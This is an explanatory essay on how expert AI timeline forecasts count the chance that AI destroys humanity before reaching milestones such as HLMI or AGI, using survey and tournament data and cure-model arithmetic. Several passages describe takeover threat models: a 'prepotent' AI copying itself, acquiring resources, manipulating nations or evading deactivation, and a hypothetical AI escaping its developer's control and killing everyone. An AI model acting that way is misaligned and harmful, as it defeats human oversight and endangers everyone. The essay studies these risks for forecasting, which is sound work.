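# How expert AI timelines count the chance that AI destroys humanity before AI research succeeds

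## What does an AI timeline forecast say, and where does catastrophe fit in it?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually human level or above across most kinds of work. AI researchers, company executives, philosophers and people with a good record of predicting political events make these forecasts, and funders, policymakers and people choosing a career try to plan around them. Any such forecast has to account for futures in which AI never reaches the stated level, including those in which it destroys humanity first. Forecasters have counted that possibility in different ways, and some of the best-known dates were given on the assumption that it doesn't happen.

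A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a particular milestone, and "success" means reaching it. The milestone in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 AI researchers answered, is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no settled definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A machine that could do all office work but could not repair a boiler might meet the Institute's definition but would not meet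 AI Impacts'. Two people can therefore forecast different years only because they define the milestone differently. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from the valley, though they cannot tell later exactly when they entered it.

### Reading the curve

Since nobody knows the year, a careful forecaster gives every future year a probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. Those probabilities together make up a timeline distribution. On a graph they form a curve that starts near zero and can only rise or stay level, because a milestone that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2036. An imaginary forecaster, writing in 2026, might give these points on her curve:

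| By the end of | Probability that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2035 | 30% |
| 2042 | 50% |
| 2060 | 75% |
| 2110 | 90% |
| 2200 | 92% |
| Any later year | 92% |

Her 10% year is 2030 and her 90% year is 2110. Her median year, the first by which she gives the milestone at least a 50% chance, is 2042. She thinks it as likely as not that 2042 will end without the milestone, so her median is a much weaker claim than "AI will match humans in 2042". The curve is also lopsided, with 12 years between her 10% year and her median and 68 between her median and her 90% year.

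Real forecasts have much the same shape. Ord describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is well known for expecting early dates. It forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his probability of arrival reaches 10% in 2027 and 90% some time after 2050. Ord objects to publishing "four years" as a summary of this forecast because most listeners will hear "between three and five".

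Recommendations differ on which points of the forecast curve to publish. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the AI Impacts data and recommends giving at least two points, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, its own figures for the automation of all tasks or occupations. *AI Risk timelines*, a January 2026 essay, argues that the headline should be the year the probability reaches 10%, because with extinction at stake, a deadline set at even odds comes too late.

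The average date is also a poor candidate. Koby Lewis, in a LessWrong post summarised by the aggregator Pulse Augur, prefers the median or another percentile because the average has no defined value if AGI might never come. Even a 1% chance of "never" makes it undefined. Averaging many people's answers is also unreliable, because a few extreme answers can distort the result. When AI Impacts asked researchers how many years it would take until HLMI was 90% likely, the median reply was 50 years, but a handful of enormous answers raised the mean to about 457,000, according to Adamczewski's tabulation. Extreme answers affect the median much less, which is one reason it became the usual headline figure.

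Forecasts cited in 2026 range from "already here" to the end of the century. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3% thought that AGI already exists. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2033. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest AI Impacts survey puts HLMI at 2042 and the automation of every occupation at 2098.

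### What is missing at the top

The imaginary forecaster's curve levels off at 92%. The remaining 8% is her never share (q), the probability that the milestone never arrives, whatever the reason. A curve can coherently level off below 100%, but some of the usual summary numbers may then not exist. With a never share of 12%, she would have no 90% year, and with one above 50%, she would have no median.

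Readers of published timelines may easily miss this because many of the curves go to 100%, partly for a technical reason. AI Impacts collected three points from each respondent and fitted a gamma curve, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, through or near them. Every gamma curve approaches 100% over time. A respondent who thought there was a 10% chance the milestone would never come would therefore still get a curve on which it was certain to come eventually. Adamczewski points out that respondents entered their three numbers without seeing the curve.

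The never share is also easy to confuse with the chance that the milestone comes late. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) for the probability that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. The remaining 20% includes futures in which AGI never comes, but also ones in which it arrives after 2100 or exists without the panel being able to agree that it does. So 20% is something like an upper limit on that expert's never share.

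The Institute then asked when this agreement would come, assuming it comes before 2100. Experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 0.8, the probability of AGI before 2100, removes the assumption and gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is rough, since the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other. Anyone who reports that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050 has left out the condition that AGI comes before 2100.

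### Four kinds of future

A never share lumps together futures that have little in common. For the purpose of dating a milestone, every possible future belongs to one of four kinds, and the imaginary forecaster can divide her 100% among them:

| Kind of future | What it includes | Her probability |
|---|---|---|
| The milestone arrives | Everything that may follow, good or bad | 92% |
| AI destroys humanity first | An AI system that falls short of the milestone ends the human story | 1% |
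| Another catastrophe ends progress first | A nuclear war or pandemic from which research never recovers | 2% |
| The milestone never comes for other reasons | Technical failure, a lasting ban, lost interest | 5% |

The 8% chance that AI research never succeeds is the sum of the lower three rows. It includes the 1% chance that AI destroys humanity first. The numbers are invented, and a forecaster who takes AI very seriously might well consider a ban more likely than all the catastrophes combined.

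Surveys have rarely offered all of these as answers. In the Cybernews poll, 3.9% of the researchers said that AGI cannot be achieved. That figure is a share of respondents rather than a probability anyone gave, and it covers only technical impossibility. Someone who thinks AGI is feasible but expects a treaty to ban it permanently would put a high probability on AGI never arriving, yet would not be counted in the 3.9%.

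### Destruction before success and extinction after it

Nearly all the extinction probabilities that appear in the press belong in the top row of that table. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) estimates a chance of about 50% that everyone dies "because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems". By most definitions, such systems would already have met the milestone. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, discusses what would happen if humanity built superintelligence with current methods. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He didn't specify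 the order of events, but he was joining an argument about superhuman systems that a departing colleague expected soon.

None of this lowers a timeline curve, because in the futures that worry Irving and Scher, the deaths come after the milestone. Suppose the imaginary forecaster thinks 20 of the 92 percentage points she gives to success end in extinction some years later. Her total probability of extinction from AI is then 21%, but her timeline is still the one in the first table, with a median of 2042. A reader who assumed that the milestone never arrives in any of that 21% would wrongly cut 20 points off the top of the curve.

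Survey questions differ in whether they specify that catastrophe comes after AI research succeeds. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then to divide 100% among long-run outcomes. The median answer for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Because the question assumes HLMI, those answers cover only what happens after success. AI Impacts also asked for the probability that "future AI advances" cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no mention of HLMI. In the latest round, according to Portfolio, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A respondent who answered 10% may have counted only catastrophes after HLMI, or may have included a few percentage points for catastrophes before it, and the published figures don't distinguish the two.

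Whether a disaster comes before or after success also depends on how the forecaster defines success. Ord forecasts AI powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were at odds with ours, and fast enough to double the rate of scientific and technological progress. An AI that took over would already have met the first condition, so Ord's milestone leaves very little room for a takeover beforehand. HLMI is far more demanding because it requires superiority at every task. A system that was superb at hacking and biology but hopeless at manual trades would not qualify as HLMI, so if it killed everyone, the disaster would come before the milestone.

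### Extinction, existential catastrophe and setbacks

"Catastrophe" covers events of very different severity. Extinction means that no human beings remain. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for instance if people live on but irreversibly lose control over their future. People sometimes conflate the two when they repeat a forecast. Scher cites the AI Impacts result as a median view of about 10% that the technology "kills us all", but respondents were giving a probability for extinction or severe disempowerment. Portfolio warns its readers against that reading.

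Other definitions of catastrophe set a much lower threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to produce an outcome on that scale by 2030 under business as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to a September 2026 Insider.gr report relaying Bloomberg. A death toll of 10% would be some 800 million people, and the more than seven billion survivors would include many who can write software.

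A disaster's effect on a timeline depends on whether AI research ever resumes. If it does, the disaster is a setback. For example, a war that shut the leading laboratories for 15 years might delay the milestone from 2042 to 2057. Setbacks shift the curve to the right without lowering its ceiling, and only an event that ends research permanently adds to the never share. Extinction would add to it. An existential catastrophe short of extinction may or may not, since a permanent tyranny could keep its AI laboratories running and reach the milestone on schedule. The high probabilities in the 272-expert study therefore provide evidence mostly about possible delay and almost none about q.

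### Three ways to count catastrophe

After sorting her futures this way, a forecaster still has to decide what her published curve describes. An all-inclusive forecast covers every future and counts those in which catastrophe comes before the milestone as futures without the milestone. The table that levels off at 92% is a forecast of this kind. A conditional forecast covers only the futures in which no catastrophe comes before the milestone, so she would drop the 3% in the two catastrophe rows and rescale the rest, which raises the maximum to about 95%. A catastrophe-removed forecast describes an imagined world in which catastrophes cannot happen, so she would have to work out when the milestone would have come even in the histories that a catastrophe would otherwise have ended.

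The Institute's 2050 is none of these, because its experts gave dates assuming that AGI comes before 2100, which excludes technical failure and lasting bans along with every catastrophe. The most widely quoted date comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 "if science continues undisrupted". Taken literally, this looser premise rules out setbacks as well as extinction, and a respondent could have read it as asking for either a conditional forecast or a catastrophe-removed one.

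## How could AI destroy humanity before AI research succeeds, and how likely do forecasters think it is?

If a forecaster thinks no catastrophe can come before the milestone, the way she counts catastrophe doesn't affect her timeline. Most arguments for extinction from AI concern machines that would already have reached the milestone. For AI to destroy humanity earlier, either a system that still falls short of people in important ways would have to kill everyone, or people would have to do it with such a system's help.

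### An AI that nobody can stop but that is not generally intelligent

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that AI could cause human extinction without ever reaching human level. They call an AI system "prepotent", regardless of how intelligent it is, if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through agriculture and industry, and if people then alive could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. Altering the change does not count as stopping it.

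Critch and Krueger suggest several abilities that might make a system prepotent. One is doing research and engineering better than the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined, which they call technological autonomy. Another is copying itself and using up physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. A third is manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources. They compare the danger of fast copying to that of a virus, which can destroy a large animal as a side effect of making more viruses. The virus can do this without being more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense, because it only has to solve the specific problem of getting past the immune system.

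Critch and Krueger conclude that a prepotent AI would probably kill everyone if its makers deployed it without any effort to make it safe. By definition, a prepotent AI makes large changes to the Earth that nobody can undo. They call their reasoning the human fragility argument. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore make it unlivable for people. Any particular path to extinction is unlikely, but there are many. Critch and Krueger don't estimate how much safety effort would be enough, and they don't claim that anyone is likely to build such a system.

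Technological autonomy is weak support for the claim that extinction could come before AI research succeeds, since a system that outdoes the world's best researchers would already meet most definitions of success. Fast copying and manipulation support the claim better because a narrow system might be capable of either. But the virus comparison only partly holds. A virus can be simple because the animal's own cells supply the machinery that copies it. An AI could borrow the world's computers in a similar way, but it could not use up the planet's oxygen or water just by spreading through computers. It would need mines, factories and power stations, and running those against human opposition takes a wide range of skills, so the system would be much closer to success as researchers define it. Manipulation is also not enough by itself, since something else would still have to kill people after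 they handed over their resources.

Forecasters had much the same argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts, estimated long-run risks and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Institute, reports that some thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. Others answered that AI might need to succeed only once, and that it could use bioweapons, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains. Some added that an AI might improve itself until it had the means. This last argument is a reason to expect extinction in general, but gives little reason to expect it before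 AI research succeeds, because an AI that had improved itself so far would probably have passed that milestone first.

Some evidence suggests that even sceptics take fast copying seriously. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the Institute's research director about a later project. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the rest at 0.1%. Karger and his colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would change these people's minds. The event that would most change the worried group's minds was a finding by an independent evaluator, such as METR, that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but if it happened, their own estimate of extinction would rise tenfold,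 to 1%.

### Pandemics, nuclear war and the race to build AI

A weaker AI could also help people do the killing. It might help a small group design and produce a pathogen, or falsely warn a nuclear-armed government of an attack. One country might also attack another to stop it from building a powerful AI first, even if neither used AI weapons. Strictly, that war belongs with the catastrophes not caused by AI, since no AI kills anyone. A pandemic designed with an AI's help could go in either category. The choice affects how much of the risk a forecaster attributes to AI, but not her never share.

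For her timeline, it matters more whether the disaster ends AI research for good. The tournament's forecasts give a rough way to judge this. For several causes, participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the chance of extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe suggests how often each kind of catastrophe would lead to extinction. The table below shows the superforecasters' median probabilities for 2100, as Hadshar reports them, with this ratio in the last column.

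| Cause | Kills over 10% of humanity | Extinction | Share of catastrophes that end in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 1 in 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | about 1 in 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | about 1 in 80 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | about 1 in 560 |

Dividing one median by another is crude, but the differences are large. These forecasters thought that nearly all nuclear wars and pandemics on this scale would leave survivors. The AI figure covers systems from both before and after the milestone, and one likely reason it is so much higher is that an AI could hunt for survivors. If a weak AI only helps someone start a pandemic, the chance of extinction should be closer to the figure for engineered pathogens.

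In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within about a century at 3.3%, 330 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. His estimate covers a wider class of outcomes and two more decades, but those differences seem unlikely to explain most of the gap. A forecaster who agrees with him should give much more weight to the possibility that a weak AI helps cause extinction.

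Famine is the main way a nuclear war could threaten people far from the bombs. According to Williams and the Institute's summary of the tournament's more general questions, superforecasters and experts each gave about a 6% chance that world production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within three years at some point by 2100. Most thought nuclear war was the most likely cause. Since the superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of extinction from all causes by then, they must have expected most famines of this size to leave survivors. Those survivors would put more urgent needs ahead of training large AI models. A forecaster who thinks their descendants would never rebuild the chip factories and data centres should add the chance of such a collapse to her never share, even though humanity survives.

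War could also bring the milestone closer. Karger told Rodriguez that a declared war between superpowers before 2030 would change the worried group's estimates considerably. He thought this might be because they expected war to increase investment in AI, perhaps through an effort like the Manhattan Project. A war over AI could therefore delay the milestone by destroying laboratories or hasten it by increasing government spending, but in most cases neither effect would be permanent.

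### When a disaster inside a laboratory counts as success

Suppose that a company trains an AI able to do nearly every human job and tells nobody outside. A month later, the AI escapes from the company's control and kills everyone. Whether AI research succeeded first depends on how the forecaster worded the milestone:

| Milestone | Did AI reach it before everyone died? |
|---|---|
| AI is able to do most human professions | Yes, even if nobody had tested it on most of them |
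| A developer publicly announces such an AI | No |
| Such an AI is commercially available and cheap | No |
| World output in one year is more than 15% above its previous record | No |

All four kinds of wording are in use. Some Metaculus questions depend on a public announcement, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel counts only a commercial system as AGI. The definition of HLMI includes cost as well as ability, so the company's secret system might have all the necessary skills but be too expensive to qualify.

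The growth threshold in the last row is the definition of "transformative AI" from a survey that the tournament's organisers ran afterwards. The survey's definition of AGI was a world in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or one in which AI brings about a comparably profound transformation "in economic terms or otherwise". Read literally, everyone's death might count as such a transformation, though the organisers presumably did not intend that.

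Definitions based on economic growth are especially likely to miss a sudden disaster. In November 2020, users of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, answered prediction questions about AI. Two of these concerned the chance of an AI catastrophe if the world economy first doubled within one year or within four. One user objected that AI might well kill everyone before GDP rose so fast, so both questions applied only if this view was wrong. Someone with that view would assign a large probability to any growth milestone never being reached, even if they think AI will soon surpass people at everything.

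The imaginary forecaster gave success a 92% chance, including a 20% chance that extinction follows, and gave AI a 1% chance of destroying humanity first. Suppose her milestone required only that AI have a certain ability, and that 6 of those 20 percentage points are cases where the AI kills everyone before anyone can buy it. If she switches to a milestone that requires a commercial product, those 6 points move from extinction after success to destruction before it. The chance of success falls to 86%, so there is no longer a year by which she gives success a 90% chance, and the chance that AI destroys humanity first rises to 7%. Her beliefs about what will happen have not changed, and her total probability of extinction from AI is still 21%.

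AI also can't destroy humanity before reaching a milestone it has already reached. The researchers in the Cybernews poll who thought AGI already exists should put the chance that AI destroys humanity before AGI at zero, however dangerous they think AI will become. Someone who disagrees with them may be using a stricter definition of AGI, under which AI could still destroy humanity first.

### Estimates before and after AGI

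One of the 2020 LessWrong questions was almost exactly about this outcome: "Will we experience an existential catastrophe before we build AGI?" AGI meant a single system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Catastrophes from any cause counted, including nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, but events that would only slow research down did not. One user answered 1%.

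Answers to a companion question, on whether AGI itself would cause an existential catastrophe, were much higher. One user gave 40%, another gave 58%, and a third noted that the highest answer so far was 85%. The user who gave 40% also listed reasons why AGI might never come, including a global totalitarian regime, a collapse in AI funding and interest, and a deadly flu escaping from a laboratory, but did not list an AI destroying humanity first. These are a few people on a forum that attracts those worried about AI, so their answers don't represent expert opinion. But even though they expected AI to be extremely dangerous, they seem to have expected almost all of the danger to come after AGI.

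The tournament's estimates come from many more people but don't separate extinction before the milestone from extinction after it. These are the medians for AI that Hadshar reports, with about 30 AI experts in the expert group:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity: experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
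| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes extinction: experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and experts across all the tournament's fields gave 6%. For extinction from AI, the experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups' records so far don't show which to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions with answers by mid-2025 and finds that the groups did about equally well overall. Accuracy over three years is also weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

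### Why total extinction risk is an upper limit

These figures still limit how likely extinction before success can be. If humanity dies out before the milestone and by 2100, it has died out by 2100. The total risk of extinction by 2100 therefore includes every such future, along with those in which the milestone comes first and extinction follows. If *E* is the year of extinction and *M* the year of the milestone, then:

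P(*E* < *M* and *E* ≤ 2100) ≤ P(*E* ≤ 2100)

A superforecaster with the median views should therefore put the chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100, before AI research succeeds, at no more than 1% for all causes and no more than 0.38% for AI. For the experts, the limits are 6% and 3%. These limits also apply to each group's median answer, because if everyone's answer is at or below their own limit, the median answer can't be above the median limit. They cover only extinction by 2100, and exclude a permanent collapse that left a million people alive, which would also stop AI research.

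The chance that AI destroys humanity before the milestone, by 2100, also can't exceed the chance that the milestone hasn't arrived by then. This limit is useful for the forecasts of people who are very worried about AI. Karger's worried group gave a 25% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but also an 88% chance that AI would by then surpass human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. That leaves 12% for futures without such AI, so less than half of the 25% can be extinction before that milestone. The share must be smaller still, because the 12% also includes futures where slow research, bans or other obstacles prevent such AI.

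A follow-up to the tournament does not clearly show how much of the risk comes after success, because its question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not specify a cause of extinction. The organisers asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters answered 1% and experts 6%. Without that assumption, the same superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%, and experts had put it at 2%. Hadshar describes the superforecasters' change as a more than fourfold increase in AI extinction risk. But 1% and 6% are also the two groups' tournament estimates for extinction from all causes, so some or all of the increase could come from counting nuclear war and pandemics.

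The reasons participants gave are better evidence. According to Hadshar's summary, one of the two central arguments about catastrophe and extinction from AI was about whether "sufficiently advanced AI" would arrive in time. Participants who thought this unlikely gave it as a reason for a lower risk, which makes sense only if they thought the danger came mainly from advanced systems. If so, the chance that AI causes extinction before AI research succeeds should be well below the limits of 0.38% and 3%, although the published medians aren't enough to work out how far below.

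### Percentages and "1 in X"

All these probabilities are small, and people are bad at estimating small probabilities. Karger said in the interview that researchers do not know how to elicit such forecasts, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the tournament. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten examples of other probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X" for the same outcomes. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower, respectively.

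These results come from the tournament's full report, which the Institute introduced in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). In the discussion below that announcement, one reader wondered whether an expert median of 2% for extinction from AI might have been 1 in 50,000 if the question had asked for odds. Another suspected that the list of very unlikely events had lowered the answers more than the switch to odds had. The follow-up can't separate the two effects, because it changed the format and added the examples at the same time. A better test would show everyone the same examples, as percentages for some people and as odds for others.

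The low answers also don't fit with what graduates thought about the more distant future. Williams reports that the median answer in the public survey was 2500 when they had to name a year by which humanity would be extinct. Someone who thinks extinction is as likely as not by 2500 can hardly put the chance by 2100 at 1 in 15 million, unless they expect almost all the danger to come after 2100. More plausibly, most of them had no settled probability in mind when they answered the question and were influenced by how it was asked.

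The superforecasters and experts were more consistent. When asked about the year of extinction, superforecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening by 2250, which is compatible with their 1% by 2100. Experts gave it a 5% chance by 2080, close to what their 6% by 2100 implies. A member of the Institute's staff also argued that the format probably affected both groups less than the public, because most experts already had considered views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but the effect on the public was so large that a much weaker one would still matter. If the "1 in X" format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3% for extinction from AI would become 0.03%. The single answer of 1% on LessWrong is even harder to interpret, because 1% is the lowest whole percentage above zero, and someone who thinks the chance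 is 1 in 10,000 might well round up to it.

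## How far does a chance of "never" move the median?

Once a forecaster has settled on a never share, simple arithmetic determines how much it delays her median. Her forecast has two ingredients: the chance that the milestone ever arrives, which is 1 − *q*, and the dates she expects if it does. Let *G*(*t*) be the probability that the milestone has arrived by year *t*, given that it arrives at some time. *G* climbs all the way to 100%, because it leaves out the futures in which the milestone never comes. Multiplying the two ingredients gives her all-inclusive forecast, *F*(*t*):

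*F*(*t*) = (1 − *q*) × *G*(*t*)

Her median is the year in which *F* reaches 50%. Dividing both sides by 1 − *q* shows that this is the year in which

*G*(*t*) = 0.5 / (1 − *q*)

A never share of 20% moves the median later, because *G* then has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, rather than the 50% needed when the never share is zero.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 figures, experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The all-inclusive median is the date when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. A straight line between the two dates puts it at about 2057, seven years later than the published median. The remaining 20% includes some chance that AGI arrives after 2100 rather than never, but this doesn't affect the result because either way AGI hasn't arrived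 by 2057.

### How the delay grows

The delay depends on the shape of *G*. The exponential distribution is an easy shape to work with, and it gives the milestone the same chance of arriving every year until it does. If that chance is about 4.5% a year, the median is 15 years away. The table below keeps this *G* fixed and raises the never share. The last three columns give the years until the all-inclusive forecast reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

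| Never share (*q*) | Level *G* must reach for the median | 10% | 50% (median) | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 2.3 | 15 | 49.8 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 2.3 | 15.2 | 51.9 |
| 5% | 52.6% | 2.4 | 16.2 | 63.7 |
| 10% | 55.6% | 2.5 | 17.5 | never |
| 20% | 62.5% | 2.9 | 21.2 | never |
| 30% | 71.4% | 3.3 | 27.1 | never |
| 40% | 83.3% | 3.9 | 38.8 | never |
| 50% | 100% | 4.8 | never | never |

If the only way AI research never succeeds is that AI destroys humanity first, and the chance of that is 1%, it delays the median by less than three months. In the tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. These are upper limits on the chance that AI destroys humanity before research succeeds by then, because they also include extinction after success. A 0.38% chance would delay this median by about one month, and a 3% chance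 by about eight months.

Such delays are much smaller than the other uncertainties in a timeline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers asked for the years in which HLMI would reach set probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away. Those asked for probabilities in set years put it 34 years away. Changing the question format moved the median far more than a 1% or even a 10% chance of "never" would.

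A 30% chance of "never" moves the median from 15 years to 27, even though the forecaster's view of how fast research will go, if it succeeds, has not changed. Suppose she assigns that entire 30% to AI destroying humanity first. A reader who sees only "27 years" may think she is sceptical about AI progress, but she agrees with a forecaster whose median is 15 years about the pace of successful research. They disagree about how likely humanity is to survive to see it.

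The delay also grows faster than the never share. Raising the never share from 0% to 10% adds two and a half years, while raising it from 30% to 40% adds almost twelve. This is because at high never shares, the median falls where *G* is close to 100% and its curve is nearly flat. A small chance of destruction can therefore matter more to someone who already doubts that the milestone will come. If other causes give her a never share of 40%, adding one percentage point for AI delays her median by almost two years.

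The 10% year moves much less than the median. Even a 40% chance of "never" delays it by less than two years, because *G* only has to reach 16.7% instead of 10%. This is another reason to publish an early point on the curve as well as the median, at least for readers who mainly want to know how soon AI might arrive.

### Flat and peaked forecasts

For small never shares, there is a quick way to estimate the delay. The level that *G* must reach, 0.5/(1 − *q*), is then roughly 0.5 + *q*/2, so the curve has to climb by an extra *q*/2. If it rises at a rate of *g* per year around its median *m*, the climb takes about

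delay ≈ *q* / (2 × *g*(*m*))

Here *g* is the density of *G*, the probability it gives to each year. The exponential curve in the table rises by about 2.3 percentage points a year at its median. For a never share of 1%, the rule gives a delay of 0.22 years, which is almost exactly right. For 10%, it gives 2.2 years instead of the true 2.5, and for 30%, it gives 6.5 years instead of 12.1. The rule underestimates the delay because it treats the curve as a straight line, but the curve gets flatter over time.

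The rule also explains why the same never share can delay two forecasters' medians by very different amounts. Suppose both have a never share of 10% and would have a median of 15 years without it. Including the never share moves each median to the point where the original curve reaches 55.6% instead of 50%. One forecaster is fairly sure of her date, and her curve rises by 10 percentage points a year around the median, so her median moves back by about seven months. The other has almost no idea when the milestone will come, and his curve rises by 1 point a year, so his median moves back by more than five years.

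The imaginary forecaster from earlier, with a median of 2042, falls between these two. Her all-inclusive curve rises from 30% at the end of 2035 to 50% at the end of 2042. If the rise is linear, her 8% chance of "never" delays her median by about 17 months. Without it, her median would be in the middle of 2041. The 1% that she gives to AI destroying humanity first accounts for only two of those months.

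### Points that disappear

The same division applies to any percentile. For *F* to reach a probability *p*, *G* has to reach *p*/(1 − *q*), which can't exceed 100%. So there is no 90% year once the never share exceeds 10%, no 75% year once it exceeds 25%, and no median once it exceeds 50%. If *G* approaches 100% without reaching it, as the exponential does, these years don't exist even when the never share equals 10%, 25% or 50%, respectively.

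The mean is infinite for any *q* above zero. If "never" is replaced with a finite number of years, the mean depends on the number chosen. In the table's example, the mean of *G* is about 22 years. A 1% chance of "never" raises it to 31 years if "never" counts as 1,000 years, and to about a million years if it counts as 100 million.

### One median, many possible causes

The formula for *F* includes the total chance of "never", but not how that chance is divided among causes. If one forecaster gives a 20% chance to AI destroying humanity first, and another gives a 20% chance to a permanent worldwide ban, they will publish the same curve as long as they agree about *G*. Readers could not tell from these curves that the two forecasters would disagree about most policy questions.

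A median alone doesn't even reveal the total never share. The 27-year median in the table comes from a never share of 30% combined with fairly fast research, but a forecaster who is certain of success and expects slower research could have the same median. The two forecasts differ later on the curve, where the chance of success within 100 years is 69% in the first and 92% in the second. But a curve at 69% after a century might still be rising slowly, so someone who wants to know the never share, or what it consists of, has to ask for it directly.

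### Patients who never relapse

Medical statisticians have used the same formula for about three quarters of a century. After treatment for cancer, some patients relapse and others never do, so the share who have relapsed levels off below 100%. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, trace the standard approach, the mixture cure model, to work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952. If π is the share of patients who are cured, and *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the share of the others who have not yet relapsed by time *t*, then the share of all patients without a relapse is

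*S*(*t*) = π + (1 − π) × *S*ᵤ(*t*)

If we write *q* for π, 1 − *F* for *S* and 1 − *G* for *S*ᵤ, this becomes *F* = (1 − *q*) × *G*. A cured patient corresponds to a future without the milestone, and statisticians treat that patient's relapse time as infinite. They call a curve that levels off below 100% "improper" or "defective", but the terms don't imply a mistake. *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) explains that such a curve is part of a complete distribution, with the rest of the probability outside the curve's range.

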